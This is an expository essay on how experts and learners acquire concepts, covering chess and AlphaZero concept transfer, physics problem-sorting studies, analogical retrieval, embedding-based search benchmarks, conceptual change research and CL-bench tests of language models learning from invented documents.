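Holding thought that chess skill depends much more on calculating ahead than Chase and Simon allowed. Fast games can test this because they leave little time to calculate. In 2004 the psychologist Bruce Burns examined tournaments of blitz chess, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings, even though players had less than 5% of the normal time.

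In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to check games that the same 23 grandmasters had played at different speeds. The grandmasters made more and bigger blunders in rapid games than in slow ones. They did about equally well in rapid games whether or not they could see the board, so they could evidently work with positions held only in the mind.

The two findings are compatible because everyone can play worse with less time while the stronger players remain stronger. Recognition may therefore explain much of the difference between players, while calculation improves everyone's moves. In Chase and Simon's theory, masters do calculate, and chunks guide their calculation.

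One computer program, a transformer with 270 million weights, plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without any explicit search. In Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, it drops to nearly amateur level. The patterns of ordinary chess stored in its weights are much less useful in unfamiliar positions.

### New concepts for grandmasters

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who already have the surrounding concepts can learn a new one from a few examples. The participants were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The new concepts came from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games. AlphaZero rediscovered many human chess concepts, which *Acquisition of chess knowledge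 in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found in the program's internal vectors. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people lacked.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something learned late. For each, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with a line it rated lower. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's internal vectors after t moves of the preferred and the inferior line. They searched for a concept vector v such that

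v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

At each step, the preferred line contains at least as much of the concept as the alternative. For a plan that avoids something, it contains no more than the alternative. Many vectors can meet this condition, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

To find which of the resulting vectors could be taught, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified a concept, then checked whether it improved on other positions of the same type. This student network had to know chess already, because the game is too complex to learn from the examples alone. The test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these could be rebuilt about as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

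Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles. Nobody named or explained the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
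| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. This is suggestive, but only four grandmasters took part, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier for some of them. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped rule this out.

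If the gains are real, four worked examples can be enough to teach a new concept to someone who already knows nearly all the related ones. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness near the enemy king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two in such a position was new to them. This is closer to a new rule than to a new framework. The grandmasters' brains could also change as they studied, so the experiment doesn't show what a learner with fixed weights could do.

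Schut and colleagues chose champions because they suspected that only experts at the frontier of human knowledge could learn such ideas. They didn't give club players the same lessons, which would have shown how much the learning depended on what the champions already knew.

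## How experts and novices sort physics problems

Chess masters group positions in memory by the features that matter in play, and beginners don't know which ones those are. Physics allows a more direct test of this difference, because two problems can involve the same objects but need different laws, or different objects but need the same law.

The best-known experiment is reported in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). The researchers asked eight advanced doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to sort 24 textbook problems, each on its own card, into groups with similar solutions. The participants couldn't use pencil and paper, so they had to judge the problems without working them out.

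The undergraduates and doctoral students both made between eight and nine piles on average, and made nearly the same piles when they sorted the cards again, but the two groups put different problems together. All eight undergraduates paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two about blocks on inclined planes. The undergraduates' labels included "springs", "inclined planes" and "friction". The doctoral students mostly grouped problems by physical law. Six had a pile for energy principles, and six had one for momentum. Only five of the 20 distinct labels appeared in both groups. The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, perhaps because they had to work out which law applied before they could sort a card.

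### Two pairs of problems

In a second experiment, Chi and colleagues used problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. In two of them, a man lowers himself to the ground by holding a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. The two texts differ only in the final question, where the solver must find either the tension in the rope or the man's speed when he reaches the ground.

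Suppose the man has a mass of 75 kg, the block has a mass of 50 kg and the man starts 10 metres up. The tension T follows from Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration), applied once to the man and once to the block:

75 · 9.8 − T = 75a

T − 50 · 9.8 = 50a

Adding the two equations eliminates T and gives an acceleration a of 1.96 m/s², so T is 588 newtons. Conservation of energy gives the speed more quickly, without using the tension or the acceleration. The man loses 7,350 joules of gravitational energy on the way down and the block gains 4,900. The remaining 2,450 joules become the kinetic energy of both, so ½ · 125 · v² = 2,450 and v is about 6.3 m/s.

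The reverse case comes from the first experiment, where six of the eight doctoral students grouped a problem about a spring with one about a block on an inclined plane. In a simplified version, a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, compressed by 0.15 metres, stores ½ · 200 · 0.15² = 2.25 joules. If it pushes a 2 kg block across a smooth table, the block leaves at 1.5 m/s. A 2 kg block that slides down a smooth ramp from a height of 0.2 metres loses 3.92 joules of potential energy and reaches about 2 m/s. The objects and the formulas for stored energy differ, but in both cases the solver sets the initial energy equal to the final energy.

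A problem can have more than one correct category. One could also calculate the man's speed from his acceleration, and Chi and colleagues categorized problems like this by the law that gave the simplest solution. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, later asked several physics professors whether the most elegant solution should determine the category. The professors disagreed, and many thought that any grouping based on a correct method was expert-like.

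### What experts read into a problem

Chi and colleagues also asked two physicists and two beginners which features of a problem had suggested their approach. The beginners named things in the text, such as friction, pulleys and springs. The physicists named features that they had to infer, such as a "before and after situation" or the absence of external forces. For instance, when a girl on a merry-go-round throws a rock, there is a clear before and after, which suggests a conservation law, but neither is stated in the problem.

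In a related task, eight beginners and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge how hard a problem was. The graduate students circled fewer words, and the beginners had also circled almost all of them. So the graduate students inferred more from the same words, rather than finding clues that the beginners overlooked.

Novices also know a lot about the objects. When asked about inclined planes, one novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block and the coefficients of friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. An expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and said when each applies. Only two experts and two novices took part in this task, but the results suggest that a system with plenty of facts about a subject might still be unable to identify which facts call for which method.

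### How well the result has held up

The contrast between experts and beginners is less sharp than the 1981 experiment suggests. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, asked people whether two mechanics problems had similar solutions. Experts relied mostly on principles and beginners mostly on appearances, but experts did worse when problems looked alike, and beginners could use principles under some conditions. Among beginners with equal experience, those who used principles more also solved problems better. This makes it more likely that sorting measures something useful, but it doesn't show that sorting by principle causes better problem solving.

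Mason and Singh tested far more people than Chi and colleagues had, asking 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors to sort 25 problems. The graduate students did better than the introductory students in a calculus-based course, but the two groups overlapped a lot. Chi and colleagues had counted graduate students as experts, but the professors did much better than the graduate students. Only seven of the problems Chi and colleagues used survive. When sorting those seven, 31% of the introductory students in an algebra-based course made an energy category, which none of Chi's eight novices had done. Mason and Singh's students were taking mechanics at the time, while Chi's volunteers may have forgotten some of it.

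The choice of problems also matters. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes Veldhuis's attempt to repeat the experiment with 94 beginners and 20 professors. Two sets of ordinary textbook problems gave no clear result. With two other sets, in which Veldhuis had varied the objects and the laws separately, professors sorted by law, while the beginners' sorting was more complicated than a simple preference for objects. Wolf and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 18 professors and 23 beginners. Most of the variation was between people who made a few large piles and people who made many small ones, a difference unrelated to expertise. According to their informal survey, most attempts to repeat the original result fail, and researchers don't publish the failures.

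But in a second paper, *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (2012), the same three researchers found that a surprisingly small set of carefully chosen problems can be used to distinguish experts from beginners. This is probably because textbook problems that look alike usually involve the same principles. Most problems with springs, for example, involve a few laws, so a beginner who groups them by springs will often be right. The beginner goes wrong when a problem's appearance is a poor guide to its principles, which probably happens more often in research than in textbook exercises.

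### The tumour and the fortress

In a sorting task, people can see all the problems at once. A researcher has to find a useful precedent in memory or in all the existing literature, and people are much worse at this than at sorting.

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a tumour that surgery can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet. Some participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once.

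| What the participants received | Approximate share who found the solution |
|---|---|
| The puzzle alone | 10% |
| The fortress story, then the puzzle | 30% |
| The story, the puzzle and a hint that the story might help | 75% |

The hint was only that the story might be relevant, but it more than doubled the success rate. Many people therefore remembered the story and could use it, but didn't think of it without the hint. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and also found a significant benefit from the hint. About a quarter of the participants failed even with the hint, so retrieval wasn't the only difficulty.

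*The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) studied recall separately from use. Participants read a large set of stories and later read new ones. Some new stories had characters and objects similar to those in an earlier story but a different plot structure, while others shared only the earlier story's pattern of causes. Participants wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. They also rated how "sound" each match was, meaning how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other.

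People mostly recalled stories with similar characters and objects, but they rated stories with the same pattern of causes as sounder matches. In a fourth experiment, participants could use these patterns to tell possible matches apart when they had to choose between them. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that people had forgotten the causal patterns or never stored them. Instead, a new story with the same pattern didn't reliably bring the stored one to mind.

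One reason may be that comparing the causal structure of a new story with that of every story in memory would take a very long time. Each comparison requires deciding which character corresponds to which and whether the same events cause the same others. If A causes B and B causes C in one story, a story in which x causes y and y causes z has the same structure, but one in which x causes both y and z does not. Forbus, Gentner and Law therefore built a computer model of reminding called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". Its first stage quickly compares the new story with everything in memory using a rough measure that ignores structure, and its second stage compares the structure of only the few best candidates. A stored story with the right structure but different objects may never reach the second stage.

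Experts seem to have the same weakness in the first stage. In experiments by Laura Novick that Gentner and colleagues describe, skilled mathematicians, like beginners, often began by recalling problems that only looked similar, but they rejected them more quickly. General training in a field may therefore improve people's ability to judge precedents more than their ability to find them. Some kinds of practice do seem to help people find precedents. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) report in *Reviving inert knowledge* that people retrieve structurally similar events more easily once they have abstracted the common structure.

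A search engine can store the fortress story and still not return it. A doctor who searches for "tumour", "rays" and "healthy tissue" could miss it because the story contains none of these words. A search for "several weak forces meeting at one point" would probably find it, but a doctor who could write that query would already have the solution. A useful query between these two would describe only the difficulty: "a force strong enough to reach the target would harm what lies around it". Anyone can write this because it uses everyday ideas. Describing a physics problem at the same level might require saying that no external force acts on the system, which a searcher can't do without the concepts of a system and an external force.

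### How search software scores similarity

Most modern search systems also begin with a rough comparison, the cosine between an embedding model's vectors for the query and for each stored text. The cosine does not inherently give objects more weight than laws, so the result depends on how strongly the vectors represent each.

Suppose each vector had only four entries, for ropes, springs, forces and energy. (Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries without such clear meanings.) If the model gives objects a weight of 3 and laws a weight of 1, the three problems above become:

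- rope, asking for tension: (3, 0, 1, 0)
- rope, asking for speed: (3, 0, 0, 1)
- spring, asking for speed: (0, 3, 0, 1)

The cosine between the two rope problems is 9/10, while the cosine between the two energy problems is 1/10. If the model gives the laws a weight of 3 and the objects a weight of 1, the two values swap. Developers set these weights indirectly, by training the model on pairs of texts that belong together. When most of the pairs are questions and answers about the same topic, training does little to teach the model that a rope problem and a spring problem can involve the same law.

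The benchmark BRIGHT, which Su, Yen and colleagues published in 2024, tests search systems on 1,384 queries for which finding the right document usually takes reasoning. The queries come from fields such as economics, psychology, programming and mathematics. In some of the mathematics tasks, for example, the right document is another problem that uses the same theorem. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. A leading embedding model that scored 59.0 on a standard collection of search tasks scored only 18.3 on BRIGHT.

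Search models have since improved on that result. In 2025, Shao, Qiao and colleagues trained a search model called ReasonIR on artificial examples, including documents that look relevant to a query but don't help with it. This resembles what Veldhuis did with the physics problems, because a model can't do well on such examples by matching appearances. ReasonIR scored 29.9 on BRIGHT, or 36.9 when a second model reordered its results, and later systems have scored higher. Much of the early weakness therefore came from training, and developers can reduce it where they know what counts as a good match.

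Representing each text by a single vector also has a geometric limit. Suppose each vector has only two entries, and ten documents lie at different points on a circle. The two documents nearest to any query are neighbours on the circle, so a search for the best two can return only ten of the 45 possible pairs. If a question needs two documents from opposite sides, no query can return exactly those two.

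Weller, Boratko and colleagues tested a related problem in 2025 with a collection called LIMIT. Its documents list things that people like, and each query asks who likes a particular thing and has two correct documents. Leading embedding models found fewer than a fifth of the correct documents in their first 100 results from 50,000 documents, although an older method that matches exact words did well. Longer vectors make more combinations of documents retrievable, and larger groups require a greater minimum length. For pairs, four entries are enough in principle if the documents lie along a suitable curve, so vector length can't fully explain the failure. The models had probably not learned to place these documents where such queries could separate them.

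### Rewriting the query or reading everything

A language model can make up for weak search by reasoning about the query first. Given the problem about the man on the rope, it can note that the question is about speed after a fall, conclude that energy is conserved, and search for "conservation of energy". Su and colleagues found that this kind of reasoning raised scores on BRIGHT by up to 12.2 points.

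Current models can sort physics problems by principle because they already know physics. Kortemeyer (2025), in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking 60 questions from two old final exams, with Chi's instruction to sort them by similarity of solution. Unlike Chi's novices, the model used categories such as "momentum and collisions" and "electromagnetic induction" rather than anything like "car problems". It also answered 52 of the 60 correctly. This was a single informal test, and a beginner could recognise some of the categories, such as circuits and fluids, from the objects in the problems. The test would have been harder with problems that look alike but need different laws.

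The model's training text must have contained many thousands of worked mechanics problems. Query rewriting on BRIGHT also benefits from prior knowledge, since a model must already know a theorem to turn a question into its name. These gains are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could rewrite queries in a field whose concepts are missing from its weights.

Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues had beginners in physics analyse problems as experts do, by answering a structured series of questions about principles, concepts and procedures. This made the beginners' judgements of which problems were similar more like those of experts. A laboratory could give a model a similar list of questions for a new field, which might help it write better queries. But someone who understands the field would have to write the list, as with the concept lists in the test by Ying and colleagues.

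A model can also do without a good query by reading many candidates. If an abstract takes 250 tokens, a context window of one million tokens has room for 4,000 abstracts, enough to cover a small new field completely. The model can also search in rounds, taking terms from the first papers it finds and using them in the next query. A newcomer who sees the term "eigenvalue" in one paper can likewise search for it before understanding it. Both methods make a model much less likely to miss a document only because it lacked the right search terms.

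The model must then recognise which candidates are useful, which people find hard without the relevant concepts. Gentner and colleagues describe a study by Reed in which participants judged how useful one mathematical problem would be for solving another. They relied heavily on superficial similarity, and sometimes rated a problem that only looked similar above one with the same structure. Gentner and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have known enough mathematics to recognise a sound match. A model new to a field might likewise read all 4,000 abstracts and choose the wrong ones. It would have a better chance if the papers explained their methods in familiar terms, or if it could try each candidate on the problem and check the answer.

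## How students come to understand a new theory

The novices in Chi's sorting experiment had spent a semester reading and hearing correct statements of Newton's laws, yet they still grouped problems by springs and ramps. To explain such cases, researchers distinguish adding facts to existing concepts from conceptual change, in which a learner has to replace or reorganize the concepts themselves. Shtulman (2014) illustrates the difference with two discoveries in astronomy. Astronomers needed no new concepts to understand the discovery of Neptune, because it was one more planet. To understand that the Earth goes round the Sun, people had to start thinking of the Earth as a planet, which changed the meanings of both "Earth" and "planet".

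### A ball that seems to carry a force

Many students think that a ball thrown straight up keeps rising after it leaves the hand because the hand gave it a force. They think this force fades as the ball climbs, equals gravity at the top, and is then too weak to hold the ball up. The explanation fits what people see, and medieval physicists held a similar theory.

In Newton's theory, if we ignore the air, gravity is the only force on the ball after it leaves the hand. It pulls down with 0.2 · 9.8 = 1.96 newtons the whole way and lowers the ball's upward velocity by 9.8 metres per second every second. After one second the ball is 4.9 metres up and its velocity is zero, but it is still accelerating downward at the same rate. If two forces balanced at the top, as the student thinks, the ball would have no acceleration there and would stay in the air.

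The student can look up every term in this explanation, but will probably read the definitions through the old theory.

| Term | What the student may take it to mean | What it means in Newton's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Something a moving ball has, which keeps it going | A push or pull on the ball by something else |
| Acceleration | Speeding up | Any change in velocity, including slowing down and turning |
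| Inertia | The force stored in a moving ball | The tendency of matter to keep its velocity when no force acts |

The student can also fit whole laws into the old theory. They may read F = ma as "a harder push makes things go faster". They may agree with Newton's first law, that a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, because they think the ball keeps going until gravity uses up the ball's force.

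Students have to change several concepts together, because correcting one term at a time doesn't help much. A student who hears that force isn't something a moving ball has will want to know what keeps the ball moving. The answer involves inertia, which the student takes to be a force. Newton himself called inertia a kind of force, which probably adds to the confusion.

### What has to change

Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, treated the student as a kind of scientist who gives up a central concept only for good reasons. They proposed that the student must be dissatisfied with the old concept and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful (able to open up new lines of inquiry).

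A teacher could try to make students dissatisfied with the idea that motion requires a carried force by putting the ball on a train. A passenger who throws it straight up sees no forward motion, while someone on the platform sees it move forward at 30 metres per second. On the students' theory, the ball would have to both carry a forward force and lack one. But students can easily avoid this conflict by dismissing the puzzle as irrelevant, keeping school physics separate from the real world, or reinterpreting the result to fit their old theory.

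Posner and colleagues saw such reinterpretation when they interviewed people about Einstein's special theory of relativity. One tutor in a physics course accepted that moving rods appear shorter, but thought this was a matter of perception. He felt that someone travelling with the rod had "a little more right to say what is really happening", but in relativity no observer has that privilege. Posner and colleagues warn that people can apply the theory's formulas without changing their ideas of space and time, and that student and teacher may both mistake this for understanding.

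The four conditions describe when a student will switch theories, but they require the student to grasp the new theory first. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, argues that this is often the hard part, because the old and new concepts can be incommensurable, meaning that neither set can express the beliefs stated in the other. Young children have one concept, roughly "heaviness", where adults have weight and density, and they confidently say that a small piece of styrofoam weighs nothing. Neither "weight" nor "density" is a good translation of what they mean. The student's "force" similarly combines what physicists call force with momentum (mass times velocity), which the ball does have and does lose on the way up.

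Michelene Chi, who led the sorting study, attributes the difficulty to how students assign concepts to basic categories such as substances and processes. In her view, as summarized in *Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011), conceptual change moves a concept from one branch of a hierarchy of categories to another. The student thinks of force as a substance that a hand can put into a ball and that the ball then uses up, whereas Newton treats it as an interaction between two bodies. Until the student moves force to the right category, they will interpret each new fact about it as a fact about a substance.

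In *Mental models of the earth*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1992) studied the theories that learners build along the way by interviewing 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades. Children can answer "What shape is the Earth?" from memory, so the interviewers also asked questions such as whether someone who walked for many days would come to an edge. Forty-nine of the children consistently used one of six models of the Earth, but only 23 used the ordinary sphere. Some children thought that people live on flat ground inside a hollow ball, and others that the Earth is a sphere with a flattened top. Vosniadou and Brewer call these synthetic models because they combine what adults say with what the child already assumes, for instance that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall down. Children understood that the Earth is a sphere only after they had reinterpreted those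 assumptions.

Not everyone accepts that children have such coherent models. *Children's understanding of the earth's shape* (Kampeza and Ravanis, 2012) contrasts Vosniadou's account with one in which young children's knowledge of the Earth is fragmentary. If it is fragmentary, children may have made up some of the odd models during the interviews because they had to keep explaining.

Andrea diSessa holds a similar view of how students understand physics, which he calls "knowledge in pieces". According to diSessa, students start with many small intuitions, such as that effort makes things go or that effects die away, rather than a theory of motion that has to be replaced. Different situations bring different intuitions to mind. In one of his interviews, a university student first explained a tossed ball correctly, with gravity as the only force. When the interviewer asked what happens at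 the top, she added a second, fading force, perhaps because the question made her think of two things in balance. For diSessa, learning physics largely means learning where each intuition applies. The idea that effects die away, for example, is right about the ball's upward speed but wrong about the force on it.

These accounts predict different mistakes. A student with a coherent theory should make the same mistake even when the wording of the question changes, while a student with separate intuitions should be easy to sway. Carey reports strong consistency in some subjects. For example, whether a child thinks there are numbers between 0 and 1 predicts how the child orders fractions. DiSessa's student wasn't consistent even within one interview. Both accounts may be right, but about different subjects. A textbook for readers with a rival theory has to replace several linked concepts together,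 while one for readers with scattered intuitions needs many varied cases.

### Words before meanings

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. He reasoned that learning means testing hypotheses, and that a learner who can state a hypothesis about a concept must already have the concept. Carey's answer is a process called bootstrapping, in which learners first use new words as placeholders, symbols that get nearly all their meaning from their relations to one another. They connect these symbols to other things only later.

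Carey's main example is counting. American middle-class children can recite the number words and count a row of objects soon after their second birthday, but they need another year and a half or two years to learn how counting gives the number of objects. At first, "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" some seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four", all from sets small enough to take in at a glance. Finally they notice that each of these words means one more object than the word before it, and conclude that the rest of the list works the same way. Critics object that children could draw this conclusion only if they already had some idea of "the next number", which is what Carey set out to explain.

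Older children go through something similar with the formula for density, weight divided by volume. A child who doesn't distinguish weight from density can read it only as "something equals something else divided by something". Carey describes a curriculum in which such children work with pictures of dots in boxes. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the dots per box for density. Twelve dots in two boxes and twelve dots in four boxes represent equal weights, but the densities are six and three. The children also discuss a grain of rice, which they say weighs nothing, and 50 grains, which clearly weigh something. As they move between the pictures and real objects, the words in the formula acquire separate meanings.

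Course notes from the University of Warwick quote Carey making the same claim about force, mass and acceleration. Students learn how these terms relate before they can define any of them in words they already understand. For the student with the ball, F = ma is at first little more than three letters, and a thought experiment of Galileo's could help give them meaning. A ball that rolls down one ramp and up another almost reaches its starting height. If the second ramp is less steep, the ball rolls farther to reach that height, and if it is level and perfectly smooth, the ball keeps rolling forever. The argument uses only ramps, heights and distances, which the student already understands.

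Scientists use placeholders too. Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the Sun did to move the planets, and spent years filling in the details using analogies to light and magnetism.

If Carey is right, reading a text that one can't yet understand may be a normal stage of learning. This weakens the argument that a textbook of interlocking definitions would be useless to a model that doesn't know linear algebra. But the text supplies only the placeholders. The learner also needs cases that the old concepts can describe, and has to do a lot of work to connect the placeholders to them. Carey thinks incommensurability is always local and most concepts stay the same, so such cases should usually exist. For linear algebra, they would include ordinary arithmetic problems.

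### What lectures and texts achieve

The Force Concept Inventory is a multiple-choice test of Newtonian mechanics in language that people can understand before they take a physics course. Its wrong answers come from interviews with students, so those who reason consistently from the old theory may score below the 20% that guessing would give. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected results from 62 courses whose 6,542 students took this test or its predecessor before and after. For each course, Hake calculated the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

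g = (score after − score before) / (100 − score before)

In 14 traditional courses, with lectures, step-by-step laboratory exercises and routine problems, g, the fraction of the possible improvement that a class achieved, averaged 0.23. It averaged 0.48 in 48 courses where students discussed questions, usually did hands-on activities and got immediate feedback. A class that started at 40% would end at about 54% in a traditional course and 69% in a course with discussion and feedback. No course in the survey reached a g of 0.7.

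Hake asked for the data in talks and e-mails, and acknowledges that teachers with poor results were less likely to send them. Students were also not randomly assigned to courses, so better teachers may have chosen the newer methods. This is less likely to explain the whole difference, because an earlier study by Halloun and Hestenes found that students of four professors with very different lecturing styles gained about the same. Students in Hake's traditional courses had correct explanations available all semester, but on average they made less than a quarter of the possible progress.

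Part of the problem may be that ordinary textbooks state the right theory without mentioning the wrong one. A refutation text states a common mistake, calls it a mistake and then explains the correct view. One about the ball could begin: "Many people think a thrown ball carries a force from the hand. It doesn't. Things need no force to keep moving." *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 71 articles, with 10,265 participants, that compared such texts with other texts on scientific topics. Readers of refutation texts scored 0.37 standard deviations higher on tests of accurate beliefs, which means the average one would do better than about 64% of the people who read the other text. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) found a similar advantage of 0.41 in 44 comparisons,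 though the two reviews probably share many experiments.

The wording of a text therefore matters, even for readers without a teacher or discussion. But the effect varies a lot. Danielson and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new experiment could be anywhere from a disadvantage of 0.53 to an advantage of 1.26, and none of the 26 features they examined, such as the topic or the readers' level of education, explained the variation. Many of the texts also corrected single beliefs, such as whether genetically modified food is safe. According to Danielson and colleagues, most researchers in the field think more deeply rooted concepts may need longer and more interactive teaching than one text can provide.

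Even successful learners seem to keep their old ideas. Shtulman and Valcarcel asked 65 undergraduates to judge 200 statements in ten subjects as quickly as they could. Half of the statements had the same answer in the everyday theory and the scientific one, such as "A moving bullet loses speed". The other half had different answers, such as "A moving bullet loses force", which is true only in the everyday theory, where force is something the bullet carries. Students were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten subjects, though the delay was not statistically significant in two. In mechanics, they got 78% of the first kind right but only 50% of the second. Scientific American describes a larger study from 2012, with 150 students.

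Guessing would give a score of 50%, so many of these students had probably never learned Newton's theory. Their errors therefore don't show that old ideas survive the learning of new ones. The delays are better evidence, because most of them remained when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct answers. But some of the conflicting statements may just be harder. "Cold pennies are denser than hot pennies" would take some thought even without a rival theory.

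Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, cite studies in which even science professors were slower and less accurate when judging statements that conflict with everyday ideas. They also gave 138 undergraduates a tutorial that refuted common mistakes about life and matter. Afterwards the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately but no faster. Apparently people can reason well with a new theory without erasing the old one, as long as they can suppress the old one.

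### Where students and models differ

An exchange in the interviews by Posner and colleagues suggests that memory isn't always what keeps students from understanding a new theory. A student new to relativity read an explanation of how two observers synchronize their clocks and repeated it without hesitation, but didn't compare it with her own earlier solution. A physics instructor who read the same explanation said afterwards that he didn't remember it and hadn't tried to. He had looked only for what would "clarify my own ideas". These are only two people, and human limits might still help explain why students learn new theories so slowly, since they forget much of what they read and have only a few hours a week for a physics course. A model with the textbook in its context window is less limited in both respects. But retrieval gives it the student's recall, and research requires using a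 text to clarify one's own ideas, as the instructor did.

The better courses in Hake's survey relied on activity and quick feedback. An AI agent can have both if it can attempt exercises and check its answers. But practice changes a student's brain, while a model with fixed weights has only a written record of its attempts. Giving such a model exercises along with the documents is worthwhile, but it may not gain as much from them as a student does.

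A model may also have less to unlearn. Little in linear algebra contradicts what someone who hasn't learned it believes, so Byrnes's model would have no strong rival theory to give up. But small children have no false theory of counting to give up either, and they still take well over a year to understand it. Carey thinks this is because their earlier ideas of number can't represent "exactly ten". The model without linear algebra seems more like these children than like the student with the ball, so having no rival theory would remove only part of the difficulty.

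In other fields, the old concept would be a strong rival to the new one. A model trained on physics up to 1924 would have processed a huge number of sentences in which a particle has a definite position and velocity, and it might well interpret "electron" in the new papers as such a particle. The model would have to use the papers to override the old concept on every forward pass. Tests on models trained only on old texts could show how often this fails. Research on scientists gives some reason for optimism, since they also retain the old ideas and still reason correctly, although they have had years of practice with the new ones.

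Developers could add a refutation text for the model, warning, for example, that "state" no longer means a list of positions and velocities. But whoever writes it has to understand both the new framework and how the model misreads it. At the frontier of research, there may be nobody who does. The original papers may not help much, because researchers often write them while still working out the concepts. Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics used an unfamiliar rule for multiplying arrays of numbers, which Born later recognized as matrix multiplication.

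## Language models given an unfamiliar rulebook or grammar

To test whether a language model can learn from documents, researchers need documents whose content was not in its training text. One way to get them is to make the content up. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this on a large scale, with tasks about fictional laws, new games and invented products.

In the original test of CL-bench in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the best score of the ten models tested, solving 23.7% of the tasks. The average was 17.2%. In July, GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% with the help of a checking procedure described in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). All ten models are now old, and current ones probably score higher. Tencent, whose researchers built CL-bench with colleagues at Fudan University, reported "solid gains" in learning from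 context for a model it released in April 2026.

CL-bench has 500 sets of documents and 1,899 tasks. Experts invented some of the content, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country. They altered other content, such as scientific definitions, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The documents contain everything a model needs, so it doesn't have to search for anything. (*Continual Learning Bench*, also shortened to CL-Bench, is a separate test of whether systems improve with experience.)

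Models clearly use the documents. When Dou and colleagues removed them from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9%. But a task can depend on its documents without involving any new concept. For example, a model would need the lab report to give the melting point of the compound K-17, but it wouldn't need to learn a new concept.

### An electron in a magnetic field

In one task, the model receives a long table of positions for an electron spiralling through a magnetic field and must find the angle at which the electron entered. In the first 1.43 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds, the electron moves 1.27 × 10⁻⁴ metres along the field and 6.49 × 10⁻⁵ metres across it. Its speeds in the two directions are therefore 8.91 and 4.54 million metres per second, and the angle is arctan(4.54/8.91), or 27.0°.

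GPT-5.2 found this angle but still failed the task, because an answer has to pass all 13 checks written by experts. It didn't explain why it assumed the field lay along the z-axis, and it didn't state that the positions were in metres. The physics is standard and only the numbers in the table were new to the model, so this task is at the bottom of the scale that runs from new fact to new rule to new framework.

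### All-or-nothing scoring

The average task has 16.6 checks. If a model passed each check 92% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would solve about 25% of the tasks (0.92^16.6). A model can therefore score low even if it passes nearly every check.

GPT-5.1 did worse than that on the individual checks. Zhong and colleagues found that it passed 76.0% of them and solved 22.6% of the tasks in their own run. If it missed checks independently at this rate, it would solve only about 1% of the tasks, so the misses must be concentrated in certain tasks.

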